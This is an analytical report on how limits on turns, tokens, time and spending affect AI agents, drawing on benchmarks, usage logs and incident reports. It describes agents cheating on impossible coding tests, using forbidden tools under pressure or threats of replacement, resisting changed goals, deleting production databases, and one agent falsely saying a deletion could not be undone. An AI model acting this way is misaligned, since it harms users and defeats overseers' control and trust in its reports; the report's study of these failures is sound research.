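The share of tasks solved measures optimization power only indirectly. Suppose one in four careless attempts would pass the tests for a simple bug, but only one in a million would for a difficult one. Relative to careless attempts, solving the simple bug takes 2 bits of optimization and solving the difficult one takes about 20, yet each counts as one solved task. When a higher limit raises the success rate, we know the agent reached better outcomes more often, but not how many bits it gained.

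The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In OfficeTown, Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 51 percent of the assignments and GPT-5.6 Terra 39 percent. When Wei and colleagues gave partial credit, Terra scored 76 percent and Claude 68 percent.

A benchmark may also test for a different goal from the agent's. In 14 of Chu and colleagues' robot runs, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 millimeters and stopped. The benchmark required more than 140 millimeters, which the instructions didn't mention. Chu and colleagues examined 413 failures of Opus 5 across three benchmarks and attributed 79 to unstated requirements like this one and 19 to requirements that contradicted the instructions. Optimization power depends on how well an agent achieves its own goal, so some of these failures may count as successes when measuring it.

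The evidence about footprint is much weaker. None of these studies counts side effects among its main results. The coding studies come closest to measuring them, because a fix that breaks something covered by the project's tests will usually be marked as a failure. But the tests wouldn't detect that an agent had deleted an unrelated file or left a program running.

Chu and colleagues report that on the tasks in the robot table above, Opus 5 took a median of 103 turns per run but issued a median of only 26 motion commands. Most of its turns evidently went to looking, measuring, writing programs and checking results, so the turn count would greatly overstate how often the agent acted on the physical world. The number of motion commands may also be a poor guide to how much the robot moved, since one command can start a long movement. On another benchmark, a single program wiped a table by moving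 the arm through 153 positions.

Some of those movements were dangerous. Chu and colleagues mention planned motions that would have hit the table, and in one run the agent knocked over a ketchup bottle, noticed, and picked it up again. They didn't count such incidents, so we can't tell whether these became more common as runs grew longer. They recommend independent limits on motion, collision checks and emergency stops for real robots.

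One of Gao and Peng's examples, from the task they repeated ten times, suggests how a long run can leave a larger footprint. In the original run under a limit, Gemini took 35 turns. It fixed the bug by adding a single check, then wrote a test for it. In the original run without a limit, Gemini misdiagnosed the problem and went on for 82 turns. It repeatedly rewrote the same code, created new errors, tried to change unrelated files and still failed. This roughly fits the footprint reading, but when Gao and Peng repeated the task, they counted only correct fixes, not how many files the agent changed.

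## Experiments on how longer runs and stated limits change behavior

When Gao and Peng's harness showed Claude how many turns it had left, Claude solved far more tasks than its unlimited runs had solved by the same turn. The reminders may have helped it plan, but they also added a line of text after every tool result, and even irrelevant text can change what a language model does.

### A placebo for a token budget

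In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to separate these effects. Across 5,835 runs, agents using two open models repaired short Python programs. The main test used 136 small functions, each with a bug. Each run could last up to ten turns. On every turn, the model wrote a complete corrected program, and the harness ran hidden tests on it and reported only how many passed.

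In some runs, the harness enforced a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some prompts also stated the budget in one sentence. The placebo was a sentence of similar length describing the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations. The larger model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, tried every function four times under each condition:

| Cap enforced | Added sentence | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
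|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without announcing it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved task about twelvefold. Announcing the cap brought back 4.4 points, but an unrelated sentence used as a placebo brought back 7.2, so the 4.4-point gain is not evidence that announcing the cap helped.

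Telling this agent its budget did not appear to help and may have done slight harm. Compared with the placebo, the announcement lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.7. Under a tighter cap, enough for one attempt, the loss was 4.2 points and the interval just excluded zero. In smaller tests, Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown after each turn, advice to plan, and a warning that the run would end at the limit, but none did noticeably better than the plain announcement.

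It is unclear why an irrelevant sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues suspect that any addition to the prompt shifts the model's behavior. But they tried only one placebo, and its mention of evaluations may have affected the result.

The twelvefold saving depends partly on the hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens chosen for the uncapped runs. Of the 544 runs with no cap and no added sentence, 136 reached it. If each of those used close to 40,000 tokens, together they used nearly all the tokens in that group, and a ceiling of 20,000 would have roughly halved the saving. Most of the money saved would otherwise have been spent on stuck runs, and on the deflationary reading, limits exist to prevent that spending.

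But the cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded. On a second set of 18 classic algorithms, the success rate was 63 percent with a cap that allowed about one attempt, 71 percent with two and 82 percent with four. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11 percent of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap.

### Why turn reminders might still help

In the placebo trial, the agent had no files to search and could not run out of turns before answering, so every reply was a finished attempt. Gao and Peng's agents could search files and run out of turns, and under the tightest limit Gemini often produced no fix at all. Similarly, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, added a running count of commands to one harness because agents without it tended to keep exploring and submit nothing.

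A reminder could help such an agent without creating any sense of urgency. An agent told that it has five turns left can stop reading and write its fix, but one with only enough tokens for two attempts has little to plan.

An agent can count its remaining turns exactly, but it can't easily tell how many tokens its next reply will use. Nabi and colleagues mention this as a reason to repeat their trial with limits on turns. They used small open models, and larger ones may follow a stated budget better.

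Gao and Peng's experiment had no placebo, so some of the gain may have come from the extra text. The text seems unlikely to explain all of it, since Claude's estimated gain was five times as large as the placebo effect in the later trial. The two experiments are compatible if reminders help an agent decide when to stop exploring but do little for an agent that already makes an attempt every turn.

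### Training an agent to keep to its budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found that small models often exceed their budgets even when every prompt shows the total budget and what remains. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. With a budget of 36 steps, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters completed 37 percent of its tasks within that limit, and one with 4 billion completed 19 percent. When the budget was in tokens and nothing enforced it, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs.

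Lamb and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more common if it earns a higher reward. They compared several ways of including the budget in the reward. Here is how three of them would score a run with a budget of 20 steps:

| Result | Reward for success alone | Reward for success within budget | Same, with a penalty for overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
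| Solved in 18 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solved in 24 steps | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Failed in 18 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed in 24 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Training on success alone made the models better at the tasks, but they still often exceeded their budgets. Rewarding only success within budget made them solve more tasks in time. Adding a penalty for going over budget generally produced the best compliance, but the models solved somewhat fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes an agent hesitant near its limit, which is plausible because the agent gets a higher reward for failing on time than for succeeding late.

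The agents learned less when the harness stopped training runs at the budget. Letting a run continue past the budget and then giving it no reward worked better, perhaps because training could then discourage the actions the agent took after that point. The trained agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

Under three of the better reward schemes, the 9-billion-parameter agents learned to make more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per step throughout, although its prompt also advised it to combine calls.

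An agent that uses its whole budget of ten steps can make about 19 tool calls if it has learned to combine calls in a single step, and about 10 if it hasn't. A step limit therefore restrains an agent that combines calls less than its developer might expect, and the agent does more between the harness's checks. Lamb and colleagues also trained agents on budgets for tool calls, which an agent can't extend by combining calls.

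### Whether longer runs fail more consistently

An agent pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail the same way each time. If it is merely confused, its failures should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to ask what happens to agents' errors as they reason and act for longer. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every run fails in the same way and approaches 1 if failures are rare and scattered.

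For coding tasks, they recorded which of a project's tests each run passed. Suppose an agent passes a particular test in a share p of its runs. Then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

and the two add up to 1 − p, the share of runs that fail the test.

On a task with two tests, one agent might always pass the first and fail the second, while another passes each half the time. Both pass half the tests on average, but the incoherence is 0 for the consistent agent and 0.5 for the erratic one.

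Hägele and colleagues ran each task at least 30 times with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Incoherence was higher on coding tasks where the agents took more actions. Because hard tasks need more actions and may also produce more scattered errors, the researchers also split the runs of each task at the median number of actions. The longer runs were more incoherent, even though their average scores were similar to those of the shorter runs. Longer reasoning on science questions showed the same pattern.

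This is evidence against one version of the pressure reading, in which a long run is a sign that an agent is steadily pushing toward a fixed outcome. If agents in long runs typically did this, their failures should have become more alike as runs got longer.

This doesn't show that raising a step limit makes an agent incoherent, because the agents' own behavior determined how long each run lasted. An agent that misreads a bug early may take more actions and also reach an unpredictable result. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models larger reasoning budgets for the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

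They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but variance made up more of their remaining error. In this case, the models learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to move toward it consistently.

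Hägele and colleagues attribute this to random errors, which build up over a run unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers to an exam question reduces the variance, but an agent usually can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results. They expect some future failures to resemble industrial accidents, with unpredictable harm and no stable goal behind it.

That prediction goes well beyond test scores. Bias in this sense doesn't have to come from a goal, since an agent that can't fix a bug will fail the same test every time. The coding tasks also gave the agents little reason to pursue anything except a correct fix. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

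Scattered failures could be worse for footprint than consistent ones, because a developer can't prepare for them by watching one bad run. But the study scored tests passed and answers given, not deleted files or unwanted messages, so its results don't show whether the longer runs did more damage.

### Goal drift over long runs

An agent can also lose track of its assigned goal during a run, which researchers call goal drift. In experiments by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, agents managed a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this phase was over and replace its high-emission stocks with cleaner ones.

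All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64, when its conversation contained more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy new ones of the wrong kind.

To check whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was then much lower in nearly every case. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift grew as these accumulated. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

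Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had to maximize profits for 30 steps while emails and news stories urged them to cut emissions. The newer models didn't drift, apart from minor fluctuations.

Newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for the first 30 steps, and a newer model then continued from the same conversation. Several of the newer models kept investing in the wrong stocks, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

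The length of the inherited history also affected whether models recovered. In another test, GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions, then continued for ten more steps after it should have returned to profits, before the newer models took over. Two of them consistently recovered within ten steps when the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32. Most of the others recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what they already held.

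This kind of drift depends more on what is in the history than on the number of actions. Thirty steps toward the right goal did little harm to the newer models, but thirty steps of another agent's mistakes could mislead them. A harness that stops a run at its limit and then resumes it with the whole conversation also restores any such mistakes. Starting a new conversation with a short, accurate summary should avoid much of this problem, although neither study tested it.

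An agent's history can also keep it pursuing a goal that its user has dropped. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the standing instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept maximizing profits. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal. Persistence in this test made the agent harder to redirect, so a low drift score is reassuring only if the agent also accepts legitimate changes to its goal.

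Most of the evidence comes from one simulated fund, with ten runs per condition in the newer study. Using a hospital simulation in which agents ranked patients for treatment, Menon and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

### Extra attempts and cheating

More attempts give an agent more chances to find a correct solution, but also more chances to give up on finding one honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while the altered test required 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

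Zhong and colleagues compared runs that allowed a single submission with runs that allowed several, with feedback after each failure. The results on tasks adapted from SWE-bench, averaged over the models, were:

| | One submission | Several submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks passed | 80% | 83% |
| Impossible tasks passed by cheating | 33% | 38% |

Extra submissions increased both honest success and cheating, but most cheating happened without them. Allowing one submission instead of several would prevent only about one in eight cases of cheating.

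Whether allowing several submissions is worthwhile depends on how common impossible tasks are. If 50 of every 1,000 tasks were impossible because of faulty tests, it would add about 28 passes on the 950 ordinary tasks and two or three cheats on the other 50. If 500 were impossible, it would add 15 passes and 25 cheats. These estimates are rough because agents sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks too, and those passes count as successes in the table.

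Other changes reduced cheating much more. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time when it had to keep working, but only 9 percent when it could stop and ask for human help. The rate for o3 fell from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when stricter instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

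For some models, a good way to end the run matters more than the number of attempts. With only a step limit, the agent may have no acceptable move except to keep trying until the limit ends the run. If the agent can report that the task is impossible, it has an acceptable alternative from the first turn.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them nearly eliminated successful cheating but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved most of that performance and kept agents from passing by changing them, though some cheated in other ways. Limits on actions need the same protection, because an agent that can edit its limit could raise or remove it.

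### Deadlines and forbidden tools

A stated limit can also put pressure on an agent to break its rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 979 simulated scenarios, including some about computer security and dangerous biology. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one that could supposedly do the same job. Its instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish only by using the forbidden one.

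An agent that hadn't used the forbidden tool after a first round of up to 12 turns received a message adding pressure. Up to 11 more messages followed, each stronger than the last and starting another round. In one version, a deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour. In another, the agent's resources ran down until it might have only one tool call left. Other versions used financial losses, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, and hints that nobody was watching.

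Without pressure, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios on average. By the end of the full sequence, the average had risen to 46.9 percent, with o3 at 10.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79 percent. All six kinds of pressure were associated with more use of the forbidden tool.

The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because an agent under pressure could have 13 rounds in which to commit a violation, while an agent without pressure had one. The extra rounds would probably lead to more violations even if the messages had no effect.

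We can estimate how much this matters with the earlier formula for finishing within N turns, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Here N is 13 rounds, and p is the chance of a violation in each round, taken from the rate without pressure:

| Model | Without pressure | After up to 13 rounds | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |

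Repetition alone could explain all of GPT-4o's increase, but only about half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's final rate. The low figure for o3 suggests that its violations were concentrated in a few scenarios, which would make the estimate in the last column too high.

Gemini 2.0 Flash evidently became more willing to break the rule as the run went on. The cause may have been the pressure messages or the repeated failure of the safe tool. Sehwag and colleagues found that for some models, more than 90 percent of violations came immediately after a pressure message. This suggests that the messages were responsible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because each message also restarted the task for agents that had given up.

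The forbidden tool's name affected o4-mini's behavior more than pressure did. Pressure raised the model's use of the tool from 7.8 to 15.8 percent. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warning about its effects, use under pressure rose to 59.3 percent.

A developer who tells an agent that it has one call left may therefore add pressure just when the agent's permitted options have failed. PropensityBench can't show how much that message matters, because it mixed the number of calls left with other problems, such as unreliable data and failing memory, and attributed the later messages to increasingly senior people. Sending some agents neutral messages at the same points, like the placebo in the token-budget trial, would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having another round.

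## Usage logs and accident reports from deployed agents

Most runs in ordinary use are far shorter than those in the goal-drift experiments. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median uninterrupted run lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months.

The 99.9th percentile of run length, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that users were also trusting the tool with bigger jobs. After mid-January it fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

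### How long runs last and how many actions they take

Later logs also contain many short runs and a few very long ones. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) covers Claude Code use in spring 2026 among customers of Jellyfish, a company that measures software teams' output. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs.

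| Logs | Period | Median run | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interactive Claude Code use | September 2025 to January 2026 | 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish customers | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| SWE-chat, Claude Code only | February to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The three rows cover different people, so they don't show a trend. Jellyfish also measures in whole minutes and counts every run as at least one minute, so its median is the lowest value it could have reported.

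An agent can run for a long time without doing much. In a small sample of the longest runs, jellyfishresearch found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Runs above the 99.9th percentile for duration made about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as runs below the 90th, but each lasted at least 94 times as long as the median run, so they probably achieved less per minute.

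Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions directly in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, or roughly 40 actions. SWE-chat found a similar average in independent logs, just under nine tool calls per prompt (1,996,558 calls for some 229,000 prompts).

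A cap of 100 actions per prompt would therefore seldom interrupt ordinary coding work, while a cap of ten would cut off much of it. The higher cap is better suited to catching loops than to keeping agents under close control.

The number of actions Claude took per prompt loosely tracked how much of the decision-making the user had delegated. Anthropic had a model sort each session's decisions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

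The number of actions per prompt also rises with the user's knowledge of the subject. Prompts led to about five actions in novices' sessions and about 12 in experts' sessions, but experts also do different work. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9 percent more actions. That is about 41 percent over four steps, compared with a raw difference of 140 percent. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely as novice ones to end in a success that Anthropic could verify, such as passing tests. A long chain of actions often means that someone gave clear instructions for a substantial job, so it is weak evidence that the agent has gone beyond what the user wanted.

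Both Anthropic studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive runs make up a substantial share of activity. Claude Code's turn and spending limits work only in non-interactive runs, so the figures leave out the runs those limits could stop.

The length of a single run also doesn't show how many agents are working at the same time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As with parallel subagents, a limit on each run would not reflect that growth.

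### What stops a run in practice

People also stop agents, and their reasons suggest how often a step limit could do so instead. In Anthropic's February study, new users interrupted about 5 percent of runs and experienced users about 9 percent. The most common reason, at 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing context or corrections. In 17 percent, the user thought Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Multiplying that 17 percent by the interruption rates gives roughly one run in a hundred that a person stopped for the kind of fault a step limit or time cap is designed to catch.

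Experienced users interrupted more partly because they approved less in advance. They let Claude act without manual approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. On Anthropic's public API, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but 67 percent did on the most complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when a task has more steps.

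SWE-chat gives some idea of when people interrupt agents. Claude Code has a planning mode, which it leaves with a special tool call once its plan is ready. That call makes up 0.1 percent of all tool calls in the logs, but it was the last call before 14.7 percent of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often redirect the agent right after reading its plan, before it has changed any code. A step limit would stop the agent at that moment only by chance, since some plans are ready after three calls and others after thirty.

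An agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, which would make its questions an important safeguard. But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of runs, slightly less often than users interrupted it. The results may differ because of the users or how each team counted. A developer can't assume that an agent will ask before it does something drastic.

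### Autonomy without risk, and risk without autonomy

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude scored each one from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and for autonomy, where a high score means that the agent appeared to be working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups it listed:

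| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is working normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Planting disguised backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

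Ranking agents by how many actions they take can put a low-risk agent above a more dangerous one. An agent that checks a server every ten minutes makes at least 144 calls a day without human involvement, but very little is at stake. An agent that moves sodium could start a fire with a single call, even under close instruction.

The table exaggerates the contrast. Anthropic picked these groups because each was extreme on one scale or the other, and leaving out groups that are middling on both can make unrelated scales look opposed. Across all the groups, risk was mostly low while autonomy varied widely, and only a few groups were high on both. The backdoors are one of those groups, and Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. It can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

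### From 0.8 percent per action to a chance per run

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If every action in a run carried that chance independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible action in N would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)ᴺ

| Actions | Roughly the length of | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
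|---|---|---|
| 5 | A novice's prompt | 4% |
| 10 | An average prompt | 8% |
| 16 | A prompt where Claude does the planning | 12% |
| 40 | A typical session | 27% |
| 100 | One of the longest chains | 55% |

These figures quantify the footprint reading, since cutting a run from 100 actions to 10 would lower the chance of an irreversible step from 55 percent to 8 percent. The table already goes beyond the evidence by applying a rate from one set of agents to the run lengths of another, but the bigger problem is that it assumes the risk of each action is independent of the others.

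Irreversible actions almost certainly cluster in certain agents. Suppose one agent in ten writes to customers and 8 percent of its calls are irreversible, while the other nine never do anything they can't undo. The average is still 0.8 percent. Over 100 calls, the agent that writes to customers is virtually certain to take an irreversible step and the others are certain not to, so an agent picked at random has a 10 percent chance of taking one, compared with 55 percent if every agent had the average rate. Capping every agent at ten calls would only lower the 10 percent to about 6 percent. The developer would do better to limit the emails that one agent can send and leave the other nine alone.

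The order of actions also affects what a cap prevents. In SWE-chat, agents tend to begin by reading and searching, then edit and build more often later. Runs that end naturally most often finish with commands to git, the program that records and shares versions of code. If the changes come late, a cap prevents more of them than the formula implies. These changes are often the work the user asked for, so the cap prevents more of that work too.

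A restarted agent's chance of running into problems is related to how the previous session went. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from public logs for points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a session with at least one such problem, the next session in the same project had one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without any. Some projects are probably harder for agents, and a fault can persist until somebody deals with its cause. A user who resumes work after hitting a step limit still faces both difficulties.

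Sampling by tool call also distorts the picture by giving more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose ten agents each send one email, which can't be undone, and stop, while an eleventh makes 1,000 harmless edits. About 1 percent of the 1,010 calls are irreversible, but ten of the eleven agents made one. The 0.8 percent figure is likewise a share of actions, so we can't use it to work out what share of agents ever do something irreversible.

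The 0.8 percent figure also depends on Claude's own judgment of each call, based on whatever context surrounded it. When irreversible actions are this rare, even a low rate of false positives can account for much of the total. If the true rate were 0.3 percent and Claude mistakenly flagged one in 200 reversible actions, it would still report about 0.8 percent. The chance of at least one irreversible action in 100 independent actions would then be 26 percent instead of 55 percent. Claude could also miss irreversible actions, because whether a deletion is permanent depends on backups it may know nothing about. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept it from inspecting customers' records by hand.

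### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nobody was supposed to change anything. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's business community, refers to destructive commands in the plural, so the agent may have run several, but nothing suggests a long series.

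The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back.

A freeze is a limit of zero changes. The agent evidently received this one as an instruction, and nothing in the software enforced it. A cap of 50 turns would have prevented the deletion only if it came after turn 50. A harness that refused every command that could alter the live database would have prevented it on any turn, while still letting the agent read data and answer questions.

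The second case became public in April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, wrote that an agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company that hosted both. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* summarizes Crane's account. The agent hit a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix it, using an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realized that the token allowed this deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also traces the failure to production-level access during what should have been a routine task.

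The agent destroyed the database with one action, but first it had to encounter the mismatch and find the token. This is a real case of the theorists' password example. A step limit would have saved the database only if it had ended the run before the agent used the token, and nobody could have known in advance which turn that would be. A time limit checked between turns would not have stopped a nine-second command, and the call itself would have cost almost nothing. Narrower permissions on the token, or a rule that a person must approve deletions, would have prevented the loss. Backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

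The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents. The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Both deletions therefore turned out to be at least partly reversible, although the agent in Lemkin's case had said its deletion could not be reversed. Even people in the middle of the emergency find it hard to judge whether an action can be undone, so a model grading a single tool call out of a million will sometimes get it wrong.

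### Loops that ran up a bill

In the opposite kind of accident, agents take many actions but do little damage beyond the money they spend. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes two cases. According to the tutorial, a Claude Code recursion loop cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. Four months later, four agents built with LangChain ran in a loop for eleven days and cost $47,000, and nobody noticed until the invoice came.

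Neither story names a company or a victim, or cites a source, and the first gives a threefold range for an amount that should appear on a bill. The tutorial also teaches readers to build spending limits, so opening with large numbers helps its case. Both stories are unverified, but we can still ask whether they are internally consistent and which limits would have mattered if they are true.

The first bill works out at between $3,200 and $10,000 an hour. If an agent with a very long conversation spends a dollar per turn and each turn takes ten seconds, it spends $360 an hour, so even the lower figure requires about nine such agents working at once. A recursion loop in which agents keep starting other agents could produce that many. The second bill comes to about $178 an hour split among four agents, which is easy to believe.

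The length of the second loop is more surprising. LangGraph's default limit of 25 super-steps would have ended any single run after about a dozen model calls. If these agents used LangGraph, either someone had raised the limit far above 25 or another program kept starting new runs, each counting from zero.

The table applies three ordinary limits to all four cases, assuming that the loops spent money at a steady rate:

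| Case | Cap of 50 turns per run | Cap of one hour | Cap of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Probably no effect |
| PocketOS deletion | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect |
| Claude Code loop (unverified) | Stops the main agent, but perhaps not those it started | Bill of $3,200 to $10,000 | Stops within about two minutes |
| LangChain loop (unverified) | Stops each run, but not a program that starts new ones | Bill of about $178 | Stops after about 34 minutes |

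The dollar cap works best against both loops, as long as it applies to the agents' combined spending. Spending might exceed the cap by a few dollars, but that is negligible compared with $47,000. None of the three caps helps with the deletions.

Better-documented loops are much more mundane. They include the agent in Jellyfish's logs that woke every ten minutes with nothing to do, and some of the runs that Claude Code users interrupted because it was hanging or doing too much. These faults are common and cost little, and a step limit works well against them.

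### What accident reports leave out

Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* covers a year of accidents, including an outage of about 13 hours in a live AWS service. Adversa AI sells security for AI systems and chose the cases because they ended in deleted data. Nine cases among what it describes as millions of developers don't give an accident rate, let alone separate rates for short and long runs. Lists like this therefore can't establish that agents do their worst damage in one or two commands, though they can make it look that way.

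Short runs would dominate a list of accidents even if they were much safer than long ones. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 runs are short, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the remaining long run is a hundred times as dangerous. A billion runs would then produce 999 disasters in short runs and 100 in long ones. Someone reading the accident reports would see about ten short-run disasters for every long-run disaster and might conclude that length was harmless.

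Journalists are also more likely to report a sudden failure, such as a database deleted in nine seconds, than a gradual one, such as a codebase that gets slightly worse over forty turns. Several reports of one event can look like confirmation even when they all rely on the same person, and the coverage of PocketOS relies largely on Crane. The OECD's summary of the case is AI-generated, and The Verge warned that some details came from the chatbot's explanation of what it had done.

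Tang and colleagues come closer to a real accident rate because they started from sessions rather than disasters. In 20,574 sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. About 90 percent of these only wasted effort and reduced trust, while 1,361 did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions. Most of the 11 involved an agent overstepping its authority. For example, one agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

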